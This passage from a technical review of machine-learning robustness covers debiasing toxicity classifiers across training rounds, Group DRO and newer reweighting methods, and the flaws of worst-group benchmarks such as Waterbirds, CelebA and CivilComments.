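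The simplest test used a different half of a collection of posts from the social network Gab for each round. The bias score is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate, calculated on artificial sentences built from templates. The F1 score measures how well the model detects hate speech in real posts.

| First round | Final round | Bias score | F1 score |
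|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 21.5 | 37.9 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 17.7 | 42.4 |
| Debiased | Ordinary | 10.0 | 43.8 |
| None | Debiased | 4.8 | 38.1 |

Much of the correction from debiasing in the first round remained after further training, but debiasing in the final round worked better. Extra training alone lowered the bias score, so the fair baseline for a debiased first round is an ordinary first round. Early debiasing cut the score by 43% against that baseline, while debiasing in the final round cut it by 78% against ordinary single-round training.

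Jin and colleagues also looked at why the correction lasts. After the debiased round, identity words had little effect on the model's predictions, and that effect was less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Both the effect and its sensitivity stayed low throughout the second round.

The benefit was smaller when the two rounds used different datasets. With a first round on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, debiasing lowered the bias score on Gab only from 14.0 to 12.2, which is within the variation between runs. With a first round on Gab, the score on Stormfront fell from 8.3 to 6.9.

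Results differed for toxicity detection on Twitter, where the bias was a tendency to flag harmless tweets in African American Vernacular English. Correcting the bias directly did not help: accuracy on such tweets was 78.8% with ordinary training and 77.5% with adversarial debiasing in the final round. Debiasing an earlier round on other tweets raised accuracy to 81.2%, compared with 79.0% after an ordinary first round. A much simpler method, which erased the model's representations of words common in the dialect between rounds, did about as well (81.0%).

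Freezing the corrected features to protect them was unreliable. It lowered the bias score further on Gab, from 12.2 to 7.8, but on Twitter it cut accuracy on the dialect tweets from 81.2% to 64.8%, perhaps because a new last layer alone could not learn the task well. Correcting two biases in the same first round could also increase bias. A model debiased on Stormfront posts and tweets together had a bias score of 21.3 on Gab, compared with 12.4 after an ordinary first round on the same data.

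### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the usual yardstick for removal methods. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss within whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big],$$

where θ is the model's weights, ℓ the loss and P_g the distribution of examples in group g. Switching abruptly from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm gives each group a weight β that adjusts gradually:

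$$\beta_g \leftarrow \frac{\beta_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'}\beta_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}},$$

where L_g is the group's current loss and η sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. With η = 1, one adjustment raises the last group's weight from 25% to 48%. The network then takes a training step with these weights, and as the worst group improves, its weight stops growing so quickly.

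Group DRO works only while the groups' training losses differ. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to recognise blond hair fitted nearly all of its rare training examples, which left almost no loss to reweight. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as high weight decay or early stopping, to keep the network from memorising its rare examples.

### Worst-group scores in 2025 and 2026

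*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared recent methods on all three benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of these methods. The hierarchical version of Group DRO comes from *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025).

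| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.6% | 89.3% | 69.0% |
| LISA | Training and validation | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |
| Hierarchical Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.8% | 90.4% | – |
| LEIA | Validation | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| POTER | Validation | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |

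LISA trains on blends of two examples that have either the same label and different cues or the same cue and different labels. LEIA adjusts a trained model's outputs along the feature directions where its errors are concentrated.

POTER, the method introduced in the 2026 paper, chooses a weight for every training example before training begins. It starts from a small reference set, which for Waterbirds consists of validation pictures from the two rare groups. Optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two collections of data, then gives each training example i a score f_i. The score is high if more weight on that example would make the training data harder to match to reference examples with the same label. The weights are

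$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where τ sets how strongly they vary. On Waterbirds, this gave the 56 waterbirds on land an average weight of 10.2, compared with 0.3 for landbirds on land. Their share of the total weight rose from about 1% to 12%. Weights also vary within a group, so a waterbird whose background is part land and part water counts for more than one on open water.

The hierarchical method addresses a different weakness, which is that a handful of examples may not represent a rare group well. It trains the network to classify each example correctly even after the worst possible small shift in its features. The size of the shift is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group, so the shift is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

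Accuracy on Waterbirds has nearly stopped improving. Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting and DISPEL had all passed 91% by 2023. Newer methods reach about the same accuracy, and their main advance is that they need group labels only for the validation data. POTER also needs only one round of training.

### Why toxicity scores are lower

On CivilComments, the highest worst-group score in the comparison was 72.9%, about 18 points below the highest on the two image benchmarks. The gain over ordinary training was 14 points, compared with 28 on Waterbirds and 43 on CelebA.

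Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, trained a simple toxicity classifier, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs, with equal weight on toxic and harmless comments. It correctly classified 60.1% of harmless comments that mention Muslims but only 44.0% of those that mention Black people, and flagged the rest as toxic. Comments that mention Black people are toxic unusually often, so when a classifier can't distinguish an insult from a discussion of racism, training strongly favors relying on the identity term. Larger language models use context better, but the corrected models of Koh and colleagues showed a milder form of the same pattern.

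The worst-group score is harder to raise when there are many identities, because one threshold has to work for all of them. Suppose a model's toxicity scores follow bell curves, with toxic comments two standard deviations above harmless ones. A threshold halfway between them classifies 84% of each correctly. If comments that mention one identity all score half a standard deviation higher, the best single threshold classifies only 77% of the worst group correctly. Lowering that threshold would catch more toxic comments about other identities but flag more harmless ones about this identity.

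The highest achievable toxicity score is also unclear. Tests with the background removed showed that networks can recognise the birds in Waterbirds from the birds alone. No similar test exists for toxicity, because deleting an identity term often changes what the comment means. Human readers probably disagree about some comments, so a model can't be expected to match every majority vote.

### Faults in the benchmarks

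Waterbirds labels three landbird species as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected these labels in their 2025 paper, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose 3.5 points, from 90.6% to 94.1%. On the original labels, Group DRO and POTER differ by only 0.3 points.

Adding more errors to the training labels does far more damage. In the 2026 paper, Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels at random, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 72.9%. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2%, while POTER still reached 85.3%. Group DRO may do badly here because it gives extra weight to a group that consists almost entirely of errors. If the groups are defined by the noisy labels, flipping 30% moves about 1,050 landbirds into the "waterbirds on land" group and leaves only about 39 real waterbirds there.

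CivilComments has a different problem. Some researchers use the four coarse groups and others, as in the 2026 comparison, use the sixteen overlapping ones. Scores from the two versions can't be compared, because the coarse version can hide large differences. Koh and colleagues' corrected models were about 20 points more accurate on harmless comments that mention Christians than on those that mention Black people. If these two groups were pooled in proportion to their numbers in the training data, ignoring overlap, they would appear as a single group with 88% accuracy.

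Even when a training method doesn't use group labels, researchers commonly use them to choose the settings and stopping point, based on worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The Waterbirds validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is could not select models this way.

One of Mansouri's experiments chose the strength of an added training penalty by validation loss alone, without group labels. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than without the penalty, but worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower, at 43.1%. Even choosing by worst-group accuracy among the models with low validation loss raised it only to 44.2%, so most of the harm came from requiring a low loss.

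Scores can also vary a lot between runs. When Mansouri trained a small image network on Waterbirds with Group DRO and a light version of the penalty, worst-group accuracy averaged 57.7% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. The 2026 comparison reports a variation of only 0.2 points for Group DRO alone with a larger network, but it also gives two different scores, 90.4% and 88.3%, for automatic feature reweighting on the unaltered Waterbirds labels.

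Reruns by other researchers can differ much more. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) got 65.4% for Group DRO on Waterbirds, compared with a published 91.4%. They trained only the last layer, on features from a deliberately simple network, and used a different evaluation set, so this is not a failed replication, but it does show how much a method's score depends on the features it starts from. Some of their methods gave the same result with every random seed because fitting the last layer involved no randomness. A small spread between seeds can therefore leave out most of the uncertainty, including any from training the rest of the network.

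The small test groups also make the results less precise. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 2.3 points for waterbirds on land and 4.4 points for blond men. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise because all methods are tested on the same images, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is very weak evidence that one method is better.

A method that scores well on a benchmark may do worse if the members of a rare group look different in use than they did in training. Jo and colleagues tested this with blond men, who had no glasses in the training images but wore them in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on ordinary CelebA to 59.8% on this test, while the hierarchical method reached 72.1%. Group DRO protects against changes in how common the groups are, but not against changes within them.

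### Sensitivity to the cue and its origin

To test whether a network uses the background, Mansouri cut birds out of test pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. For waterbirds originally pictured on water, an ordinarily trained network was 93.2% accurate when the new background was also water and 40.6% accurate when it was land. The network was 92.0% accurate on the original pictures of these birds, so checking only those would not have revealed the background's effect.

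Mansouri's penalty did not work in this test. It was meant to preserve information about the bird that the background can't supply, and it raised the measure of that information from 0.289 to 0.330. But changing the background still lowered accuracy by 52.9 points, compared with 52.6 without the penalty.

A developer can make a model's uncertainty estimates more reliable without removing the shortcut. Octadion and colleagues had models output a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. In one case, an ordinary model's sets included the right label for 89% of all pictures but only 51% of pictures of waterbirds on land. Giving each group its own confidence threshold raised the worst group's rate by up to 34.5 points across their tests, without retraining. When there are two possible labels, though, a set containing both shows only that the model is uncertain.

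Researchers cannot tell from a better worst-group score which training stage the shortcut came from. Most of these networks start from pretrained weights and then train on skewed data, and giving rare groups more weight can counteract a shortcut from either stage. Researchers can trace CLIP's background shortcut to pretraining only because Yang and colleagues tested the model before fine-tuning. An ordinary ImageNet network is harder to test this way because it has no output for "waterbird" or "blond" until someone trains one.
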